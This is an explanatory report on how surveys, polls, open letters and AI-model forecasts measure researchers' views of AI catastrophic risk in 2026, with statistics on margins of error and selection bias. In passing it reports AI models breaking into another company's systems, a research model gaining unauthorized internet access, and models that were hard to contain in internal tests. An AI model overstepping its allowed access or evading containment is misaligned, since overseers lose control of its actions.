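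The models gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than LEAP's experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the models' median as 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The experts' figures from Wave 9 were 0.3, 2 and 5 percent. The models' forecasts came three months after the experts' and drew on more recent news, but nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to that.

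AIRO avoids several of LEAP's problems. Its models don't get tired or drop out, and they can answer the same question every week for many dates and sizes of disaster. They are also good forecasters. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. A regulator who wants to know whether a piece of news should change a risk estimate may find a weekly forecast from models more useful than a yearly one from people.

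Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that this record covers only a fraction of the test's questions, mainly those with the shortest horizons, because the rest have not yet resolved. Accuracy over a few weeks is weak evidence of accuracy about a catastrophe by 2050. Among human forecasters, the XPT found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates.

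Conditional questions, which ask how one event would affect the chance of another, are a further weakness. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the institute had tested AI models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Forecasting experts who spoke to the blogger thought the models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A minister choosing between a pause and a new law needs conditional forecasts of how each would change the risk.

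AIRO's four forecasters are also less independent than four people might be. They are models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text, including older surveys of researchers. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 percent. The middle two estimates must therefore both have been at least 4.5 percent, so Opus 5 was well below the other three.

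This matters because the institute chooses the models by their scores on an index of AI capability, and newer models will replace them. If a model that answered 8 percent replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6 to about 7 percent without any change in the world. The institute can easily correct for this by running the old and new models on the same day and reporting the difference.

The institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people. Models may eventually estimate the risk itself better than surveys do, but they can't replace a survey for anyone who needs to know what researchers believe, such as a legislator who wants to say that the field supports a bill. If researchers became much more worried next month, AIRO's figure might not change, and if it did, researchers might not agree with the new figure.

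## Surveys of small groups

Many surveys of expert opinion on AI are much smaller than ESPAI or LEAP. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033.

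Both figures are more alarming than ESPAI's, partly because the questions differed. The risk question did not mention AI, and one respondent had nuclear war in mind. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, an easier test than ESPAI's full automation of labor (FAOL). But the Summit's date is 65 years earlier than ESPAI's latest date for FAOL, and a gap that large is probably due mostly to who was asked.

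### What a small population changes

The organizers reported neither how many people they invited nor how many answered in all. The best clue is that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the event, expected about 160 attendees at the 2023 meeting, according to its announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. If 150 people attended in 2026, the published answers cover 39 percent of them.

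The usual margin of error for a percentage from 59 people is 12.8 points. That formula assumes a population so large that the sample is a negligible part of it. If only 150 people exist and 59 have answered, the uncertainty concerns just the other 91. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by the finite population correction, where N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample:

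√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

For the Summit, the correction is √(91/149), or 0.78, which reduces the margin of error from about 13 points to about 10. The correction ranges from 1 with a single respondent, which leaves the margin unchanged, to zero when everyone responds, because no answers are left to estimate. The margin depends only modestly on the guess about attendance. It would be 8.2 points with 100 attendees and 11.5 with 300.

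Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, advises ignoring the finite population correction when the population is more than 20 times the size of the sample. ESPAI's population in 2023 was about seven times its sample, so the correction applies there too, but it narrows the margin of error only from 1.9 percentage points to 1.7.

The correction is valid only for claims about the people who attended. The organizers described their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the communities working on AI safety and existential risk. Those communities are much larger than the group that attended, so the margin for claims about them goes back to nearly 12.8 points.

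### An interval for the median

The Summit's headline figures are medians, which need a different method. If respondents are picked at random, each is equally likely to fall above or below the population's median, so the number below it behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Penn State's *19.1*, a lesson from a statistics course, starts with five answers. The population's median lies outside their range only if all five fall on the same side of it. The chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, so the range from the lowest to the highest answer is a 94 percent confidence interval for the median.

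For larger samples, Bland, in *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, gives a formula for the positions of the two answers that mark a 95 percent interval. For a median it simplifies to

n/2 ± 1.96 × √n / 2

with both results rounded up. For 59 answers this gives 21.97 and 37.03, so the interval runs from the 22nd answer to the 38th when they are ranked from lowest to highest. Applying the finite population correction for 150 attendees narrows it to the 24th through the 36th.

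The organizers did not list every answer, but their summary gives a range for the 22nd and 38th. Thirteen people gave 2030 or earlier as the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and 43 gave 2035 or earlier, so both answers must lie between 2031 and 2035. The risk estimates are more scattered. The middle half of respondents gave between 14 and 50 percent, so the interval for that median lies within that range.

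It is even harder to establish a relationship between two answers when only 59 people responded. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.47 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship.

### Chosen for their concern

Both calculations assume that chance decided who answered, so the five-year range for the arrival of AGI may be less precise than it looks. Vrbik's *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size* lists a random sample as the first assumption. At the Summit, chance had little to do with whose answers were published, because the organizers chose whom to invite, and only some of those people came, answered, and agreed to publication.

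For the 2023 meeting, a committee of eight chose some guests for their work and for how helpful they might be to other guests. The organizers also asked roughly 25 people to recommend less well-known candidates. Almost everyone on such a list would already believe the risk is worth devoting a career to. If all 150 attendees had answered, the correction would be zero and so would the margin of error, but the median would still describe only the 150 people chosen by the committee and its contacts.

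The organizers acknowledged that their sample probably leans toward people who are concerned about AI risk. One reader of the results pointed out that it probably also leans toward early dates for AGI, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety and so are less likely to become leaders in it.

Even within the field of AI safety, the guest list may have been narrow. A critic argued that the organizers had selected people from one cluster of like-minded institutions, which accounted for perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organizer accepted the criticism of the guest list as fair. Another commenter named five other schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. These are impressions from people who know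 the field, and they suggest that the figure is not a fair average even of specialists.

The organizers also acknowledged a separate problem, that some respondents did not consent to publication. Suppose 75 people answered and 16 refused publication. The true median is the 38th of the 75 answers, ranked from least to most worried. It would be the 22nd published answer if all 16 were less worried than everyone else, and the 38th if all 16 were more worried. The refusals could therefore shift the median across a range as wide as the interval for chance. Refusals need not be so one-sided, but people with sensitive jobs, such as staff of frontier companies, may be especially reluctant to consent.

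### Whether the memos shaped the answers

Attendees wrote memos for one another before the meeting, and some took the survey after reading them. The critic described a loop in which organizers invite people with similar ideas, recommend memos by the group's best-known members, poll the readers, and then report that the field agrees. The complaint mainly concerned the finding that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Several popular memos had argued for this.

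The organizer agreed that some of the most popular memos and some talks on the agenda had made this case, but thought the effect was small. The organizers had recommended particular memos only at first, then ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably considered the question long before, and many had probably answered before reading much, though the organizer didn't have full data on that last point. Comparing answers from before and after the memos appeared would help, though early respondents might have differed from later ones in other ways. Until someone does this, the result on priorities deserves more suspicion than the medians for risk and dates, which were not the subject of the complaint.

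Mutual influence does not make the survey wrong about what attendees believe, but it matters when somebody treats 59 similar answers as 59 separate pieces of evidence about the risk itself. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the 59 attendees' errors is just 0.05, their answers are about as informative as those of 15 independent judges. At 0.2, that number falls to about five, and inviting more people like them would hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation, but people who read the same memos and attend the same meetings probably share some mistakes.

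### How uncertain the respondents are

The middle half of attendees gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50 percent chance of AGI. One commenter thought this range understated the uncertainty and pointed to two forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195. Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165.

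Another commenter correctly replied that these ranges describe one person's uncertainty, while the Summit's range describes how far apart different people's midpoints are. The two can differ greatly. If all 59 attendees had shared Kokotajlo's forecast, they would have given the same midpoint and the survey would have shown no spread, even though each attendee allowed for a wait of well over a century.

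The survey partly shows how uncertain individuals were, because 48 people also gave a year for a 25 percent chance. Their median was 2030, three years before the median for an even chance. Nobody was asked for the year for a higher chance, such as 90 percent, so the answers don't show whether the remaining half of the probability falls mostly in the 2030s or extends into the next century. A government deciding how long emergency rules should last would also need that later date.

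The first commenter accepted the distinction but still thought the attendees' midpoints were unusually close together. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of researchers gave dates from about 2045 to after 2120 for an even chance of full automation. Another reader suggested that the Summit's more practical definition, 90 percent of jobs rather than all, had reduced the disagreement. The definition may explain some of the difference, since several attendees said that physical jobs had pushed their dates later. But the selection of guests probably matters more, because it excludes the people with the latest dates.

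### Names, refusals and repeated requests

Answers are hard to keep anonymous in a field where most people know one another. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions about AI risk to roughly 117 people at a few organizations, and 44 replied. The published spreadsheet omitted names but included the affiliations respondents had chosen to give, their type of work, and their comments. Only five people gave MIRI as their affiliation, so colleagues could probably guess who some of them were.

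Fear of being recognized could change people's answers. One person who had taken a similar survey in 2020 recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65 percent when respected colleagues would probably say 10 percent. That person answered honestly anyway, but others might not.

*AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national-security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, kept every response confidential and published only combined figures and a few unattributed quotations. Publishing a spreadsheet of individual answers would protect respondents less, but it would let outsiders check the analysis, as Adamczewski did with ESPAI's data.

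When a panel is very small, even totals can reveal how individuals answered. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) surveyed 14 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and named four of them in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. If all 14 gave the same answer to a question, the total would reveal how each of those four answered. Even with a random sample of 14 people, the margin of error for a percentage is 26 points.

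The 2021 survey also shows how much a few people can change an average. On average, respondents gave a 40 percent chance that AI systems would ruin much of the future's value by not doing what their deployers intended. The five from MIRI averaged 80 percent. If they had not responded, the overall average would have been about 35 percent. At the Summit, nine of the 59 put the risk at 70 percent or more. Without those nine, the mean would have fallen from 34 percent to less than 28, while the median would have moved only from the 30th-lowest answer to midway between the 25th and 26th. The median is usually the safer summary for a small group, though readers also need to know about the nine high answers.

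In a community this small, two surveys can approach many of the same people and still report figures that differ by a factor of three. The 2020 survey drew on some of the same organizations as the 2021 survey, but its median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, against 30 percent for the 2021 question about unintended behavior. MIRI staff were a larger share of respondents in 2021 (five of the 27 who gave an affiliation, compared with one of 43 in 2020), but leaving out both MIRI and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the 2021 median only to 26 percent. The answer format may have contributed to the difference. The 2020 questionnaire offered a list of percentages, with 14 choices below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal.

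Small fields also run out of willing respondents. If ten teams a year each wanted 60 answers from the same 150 people, the average person would have to take four surveys a year. Brazilek and colleagues run monthly polls and promise that each takes less than five minutes. This is sensible, but short polls leave little room for definitions. Frequent requests could also leave only the people who most enjoy the subject answering. At the Summit, 11 of the 59 respondents skipped the optional question on dates. They may have been unsure as much as tired, and this is only indirect evidence of how people would react to repeated requests.

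### Familiarity and concern

The Summit's organizers questioned people who had already studied the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reached further into the profession and measured how familiar AI experts were with ideas from safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers among them came from one fellowship program in Cambridge, the same program in which Field ran the project.

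Respondents rated their familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field overstates this in the summary by reporting that only 21 percent had heard of the idea, which is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

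People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to study AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, and a handful of safety specialists could have produced most of it. Field reports that they made up 9.3 percent of respondents, but the career percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean only eight specialists. They were far less likely than others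 to call the risks overstated. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher on the five-point scale, where answers typically varied by 1.3 points, their presence would create a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so respondents did not divide neatly into worriers and skeptics, and quoting only one figure would be misleading. Either figure could also be quite biased, because the response rate was only 10 percent.

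### An hour of argument

Field also tested whether reading could change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the passages were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading to the last third of the survey, so people who were annoyed by the passage may have quit before the survey could record their reaction.

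Views moved more at the Harvard event in March 2026. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 180 people attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards. The analysis uses the 89 who answered both times.

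The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40 to 60 percent range beforehand, and after about an hour it was in the 60 to 80 percent range. The apparent 20-point jump comes largely from the answer format, which offered only seven ranges. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down, and 54 stayed in the same range.

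Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The experts' result could easily be due to chance, but the difference between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments is what we would expect if the talk was persuasive. Many ESPAI respondents are also new to the subject, and their answers might shift just as readily after an hour with a good speaker on either side.

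Familiarity and risk estimates were not significantly correlated in this audience before the talk, unlike in Field's survey, possibly because everybody had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Newcomers who attend out of interest can be as worried as experts, so a pattern in the wider profession may disappear in a group like this.

How much people really changed their minds is uncertain. Soares and the moderator wrote the study, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have given a higher answer out of politeness to the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Forty of the 129 people who answered beforehand did not answer again, and they may have been the least impressed. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so whether any change of opinion lasted is unknown.

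## Open letters, resignations and quick polls in 2026

Between July and November 2026, governments and AI companies had to decide whether to slow AI development, and they knew little about researchers' current views. LEAP had last asked its experts about catastrophe in a wave that closed on June 10, and the latest ESPAI answers were from December 2024. Newer evidence came from an open letter, a resignation, posts by company staff, anonymous press reports and one small poll, but most of it could not show how common any view was.

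The alarm had grown in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computer systems. The main events after that were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| September 8 to 9 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger gives his figure of more than 10 percent |
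| September 12 to 13 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown |
| September 13 to 15 | Politico's pollster questions the public in six countries |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October 1 to 9 | Cybernews polls 103 AI researchers |
| November 24 | Axios reports on the fears of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic |

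No one appears to have run a large survey of AI researchers' views on risk during these months. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the closest expert survey in time, from April 30 to July 15, but its respondents were national-security professionals.

### What 1,386 signatures count

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than people can control. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The letter's website listed 1,171 a day later, and the total was 1,386 by September 19. About 82 percent of those 1,386 people had signed by the end of the first day because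 employees had already passed the text around inside the companies.

The total is a minimum. At least 1,386 people were willing to put their names to one text, but nobody counted those who read it and refused, those who agreed and kept quiet, or those who never saw it. A rough share is available for three employers. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who counted the signatures on the evening of July 28 and took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

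| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2 percent |

LinkedIn's numbers presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If a quarter of the staff were researchers and every signatory was one of them, 17 percent of researchers would have signed. Either way, the great majority did not sign, and not signing doesn't show whether they agreed.

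It is also unclear what the signatories agreed on. thezvi, who supports the statement, credits its careful wording for much of its success. The organizers asked for preparations rather than immediate action, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. This let people with very different opinions sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

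Some press coverage missed this distinction. The headline of a CNN story carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), would lead readers to count Sawyer as a supporter of slowing down. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, correctly reported that the signatories were not asking for a pause or for slower work on today's models.

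One advantage of an open letter over an anonymous survey is that readers can see who signed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive. A government that wants to know whether companies would cooperate with a pacing scheme may learn more from those names than from the total number of signatures.

### Pressure to sign and pressure to keep quiet

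The share of staff who sign depends on more than the share who agree. Let p be the share who agree with the text, s the chance that someone who agrees will sign, and t the chance that someone who doesn't agree will sign anyway. Then

share who sign = p × s + (1 − p) × t

The share of staff who signed was five times as high at Anthropic as at Google, but opinion at the two companies could still be identical. If half the staff at each company agreed with the statement and only those who agreed signed it, then one in five of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and one in 26 at Google.

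The companies' responses give good reason to expect such a difference in willingness. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, and Anthropic endorsed the statement on the day it appeared. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google responded only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Anthropic employees could sign without fear of annoying their boss, and may even have felt awkward about not signing. But OpenAI also welcomed the statement, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and only 3.3 percent of its staff had signed by that evening. An employer's approval therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Anthropic may also employ more worried people.

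Pressure to keep quiet probably affected ordinary staff more than pressure to sign. In a company of 10,000 people, hardly anyone notices that a colleague hasn't signed, but everyone can look up who has. Employees may also fear for their jobs or the value of their shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. Well-known researchers may instead have felt pressure to sign, because people would notice if their names were missing. The number of signatures therefore probably understates agreement among staff in general and could overstate it among their leaders.

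Survey researchers can use a list experiment to measure opinions that people hide. Half of the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "AI development should slow down now". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the staff agree with the fifth, though nobody has revealed their own answer to it. The method is less precise than a direct question: with 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement in their answers, the margin of error is about 12 points. Asking a third group openly whether they agree with the fifth statement would show how many people hide their view when their answer can be traced to them.

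### A resignation and one employee's estimate

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear.

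Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right and that his own estimate of the chance of extinction within the next decade was above 10 percent. Coxon, however, had said "could", which fits almost any probability, and had given a deadline about four years away. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4 percent.

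Zeteo collected warnings from nine people, including these two. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what probability he gave to literal extinction. Most were replying in support of Coxon or Hubinger, and Zeteo was looking for warnings. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a thousand had little reason to join in and would not have made the list. The nine warnings therefore show that some people at several companies have this fear, including people whose job is to study the danger, but they can't show that it is typical.

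Anna Wang of Anthropic called the sentiment common among her peers. But people know their own circle best. In a company where 60 of the 100 people on the safety team and 90 of the 900 other employees are afraid, a member of the safety team would see fear in 60 percent of close colleagues, while the figure for the whole company is 15 percent.

Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Didier Coeurnelle of the campaign group PauseAI referred to Hubinger's estimate at a demonstration in Brussels later that month, saying that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in midair. Estimates of plane crash risk are based on counts of flights, whereas Hubinger's figure was one informed Anthropic employee's judgment, and no survey had established how many colleagues shared it.

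### Executives and pauses

In July, Amodei signed a request for the means to slow down. By September 13, he was asking companies, including his own, to actually slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and that President Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China.

The same article lists commercial reasons for a company to want a slowdown. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, make it harder for smaller or Chinese competitors to catch up, and give companies that have spent enormous sums time to earn profits. It would also give them an excuse if progress were stalling anyway. An executive who thought the risk was small might therefore have made the same proposal, though this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

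OpenAI's pauses are harder to dismiss as talk, because stopping work is expensive. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1.

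The pauses are weak evidence of what researchers think, because executives decided on them and at least the second was a response to a particular failure. A manager who thinks the work is safe once engineers have fixed the fault would pause, and so would one who fears extinction. The decision to resume doesn't prove that people inside were reassured, either. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described a company that wanted outside help to slow down, and the signatories of the July statement argued that no company can slow down alone. If the signatories were right, a company might go on working at full speed even if its leaders were frightened.

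### What insiders tell reporters

Reporters can reach people who would never sign a letter, but readers cannot tell how many people the reporters spoke to or how they chose them. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described privately asking almost every leading figure in AI which risk worried them most. Nearly all named a deadly pathogen someone might create with AI's help. But seven weeks later, Coxon's account of private conversations described fear of the AI itself.

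Both accounts could be accurate. The reporters had asked only for the greatest worry, and a person may think that a pathogen is the most pressing danger and still believe that self-improving AI could kill everyone. But a conversation with a reporter is not fully private, and executives may tell colleagues something different. They know that their answers may shape coverage, and a company can discuss a danger from criminals more easily than one from its own product.

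On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Axios did not give the share of staff who shared this doubt. By Trask's figures, the two companies had about 16,000 employees in July. If just 2 percent of them shared it, that would be 320 people, enough for a reporter to find many of them even though they were a small minority.

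For some decisions the proportion hardly matters. Axios also reported that the companies held models that had been hard to contain in internal tests. A regulator can check this claim about events by asking for the test records, and it would be just as serious if only three employees had mentioned it. Not knowing the proportion matters when someone uses the report to claim that the companies' staff as a whole had turned against release.

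### The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers

In these months, only Cybernews asked a group of AI researchers the same questions and counted the answers. Playtech reports that the poll ran online from October 1 to 9, and that anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including a preprint, could qualify. About 44 percent of respondents were from Europe, 26 percent from Asia and 21 percent from North America. Playtech doesn't say how many people were invited, so readers can't use a response rate to judge how selective the group was.

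On the pace of work on the most advanced systems, the answers were:

| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Slow down | 39.2 percent |
| Suspend temporarily | 15.7 percent |
| Keep the current pace | 25.5 percent |
| Other answers | 19.6 percent |

In total, 54.9 percent favored slowing or suspending development. The percentages fit 102 answers, 56 of them in favor. If the 102 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be 9.7 points, so the share in the whole field could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent. There would have been no majority if five of the 56 had answered differently.

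Selection bias could easily have skewed the poll's result as much as chance. If researchers who wanted a slowdown were 22 percent more likely to take part than the rest, the formula used for ESPAI would put the true share who wanted one at half. The poll opened three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when worried researchers had more reason than usual to answer questions about AI.

Respondents seemed less alarmed in other answers. Of those surveyed, 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29 percent expected it to be bad. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose misuse by people, 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 percent chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Yet 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within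 five years. Someone who put the chance at only 3 percent could reasonably have chosen that answer.

Respondents also disagreed about whether self-improving AI already exists. About 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself, which Cybernews described as helping to build a better successor that can continue the process with little human help. Another 35 percent thought this was between three and 25 years away. Two people who want to slow "self-improving AI" may therefore have different systems in mind, one of which is already in use.

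Newspapers reported the same poll results differently. Playtech led with the almost 40 percent who wanted a slowdown, and warned that the poll did not represent a consensus among scientists. Sandle, writing four weeks after the poll closed, added the 16 people who had chosen a temporary suspension and reported that more than half favored "slowing or stopping". The sum is correct, but "stopping" is stronger than a temporary suspension.

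Sandle also wrote that the poll suggests unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", but a single poll cannot show that unease has spread. Unease about the speed of AI development was already common among researchers in 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents to the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29 percent were in favor.

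### Quicker and larger polls of the public

Decision-makers had far better information about public opinion. Public First, a polling company, questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between September 13 and 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported the results by September 16. The Ukrainian-language site Irtafax gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country, less than a quarter of the margin for the Cybernews poll.

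Respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI was already good enough and continuing it to gain large benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1 to 50.8 percent chose to pause and 30.6 to 39.8 percent chose to continue. Between 55 and 65 percent thought there was at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The share of adults who wanted a pause passed 50 percent only in the United Kingdom, and by less than the margin of error, but Digi24 reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted one. The word "moderate" also has no number attached, so one respondent may mean a chance of 1 percent and another 30 percent. The answers therefore can't be compared with the probabilities in ESPAI.

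Other pollsters soon published US results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported on September 23 in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), found that more than half thought slowing down would be good. In early October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The polls broadly agree despite their different wordings, so it is unlikely that one odd sample or question produced the result.

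Politico's poll is useful to a politician who needs to know how voters would receive a law, but it is not a substitute for asking researchers. The pollster asked whether AI staff believed their own warnings or were trying to market their products, and respondents in all six countries leaned toward thinking them sincere. That shows how the warnings came across to respondents, most of whom had probably never met an AI researcher. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, pointed out to Politico that in five of the six countries at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI.

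### A change of mind, or an end to silence

A burst of public warnings can mean that more people have become afraid, or that people who were already afraid have begun to say so. The two causes multiply:

share who speak out = share who hold the view × share of those who say so in public

If 40 percent of a company's researchers fear a catastrophe and one in 100 of those says so publicly, the public hears from 0.4 percent of the researchers. If that share later rises fivefold, to 2 percent, a change of opinion cannot be the only reason. Even if every researcher came to fear a catastrophe, the same rate of speaking out would raise the share only 2.5-fold, to 1 percent. The more common a fear already was, the less of a sudden rise in public warnings a change of opinion can explain.

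Fear seems to have been common beforehand. In the December 2024 ESPAI answers that Portfolio reported, about half of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. By June 4, some weeks before the security incident became public, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Several of Coxon's supporters also described a long-held belief. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that finding ways to prevent such a disaster had been his day job.

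Some people also seem to have really changed their minds. thezvi wrote that until the July incident he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, but that OpenAI now looked as if it might need to halt and fix severe problems. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In his comment on the July statement, Matthew Rahtz, who has evaluated AI systems for three years and works at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

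These three people had all taken AI risk seriously for years. They seem to have changed their views on how soon the danger might arrive and what to do about it. If that is true more widely, a survey that covers only the chance of extinction at any time could miss most of the change. Three cases are far too few to tell, and most of the September warnings look more like long-held opinions made public.

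The organizers of the July statement may have useful data if they recorded when each person signed. Employees were circulating the text at about the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, so a jump in signatures just afterwards would suggest that the news changed people's minds, unless the organizers had also begun to press harder. Only about 160 people signed between the end of July and September 19, although Coxon resigned during that time. This is only weak evidence against a large shift in views, because by September the statement was old news and many people who wanted to sign already had.

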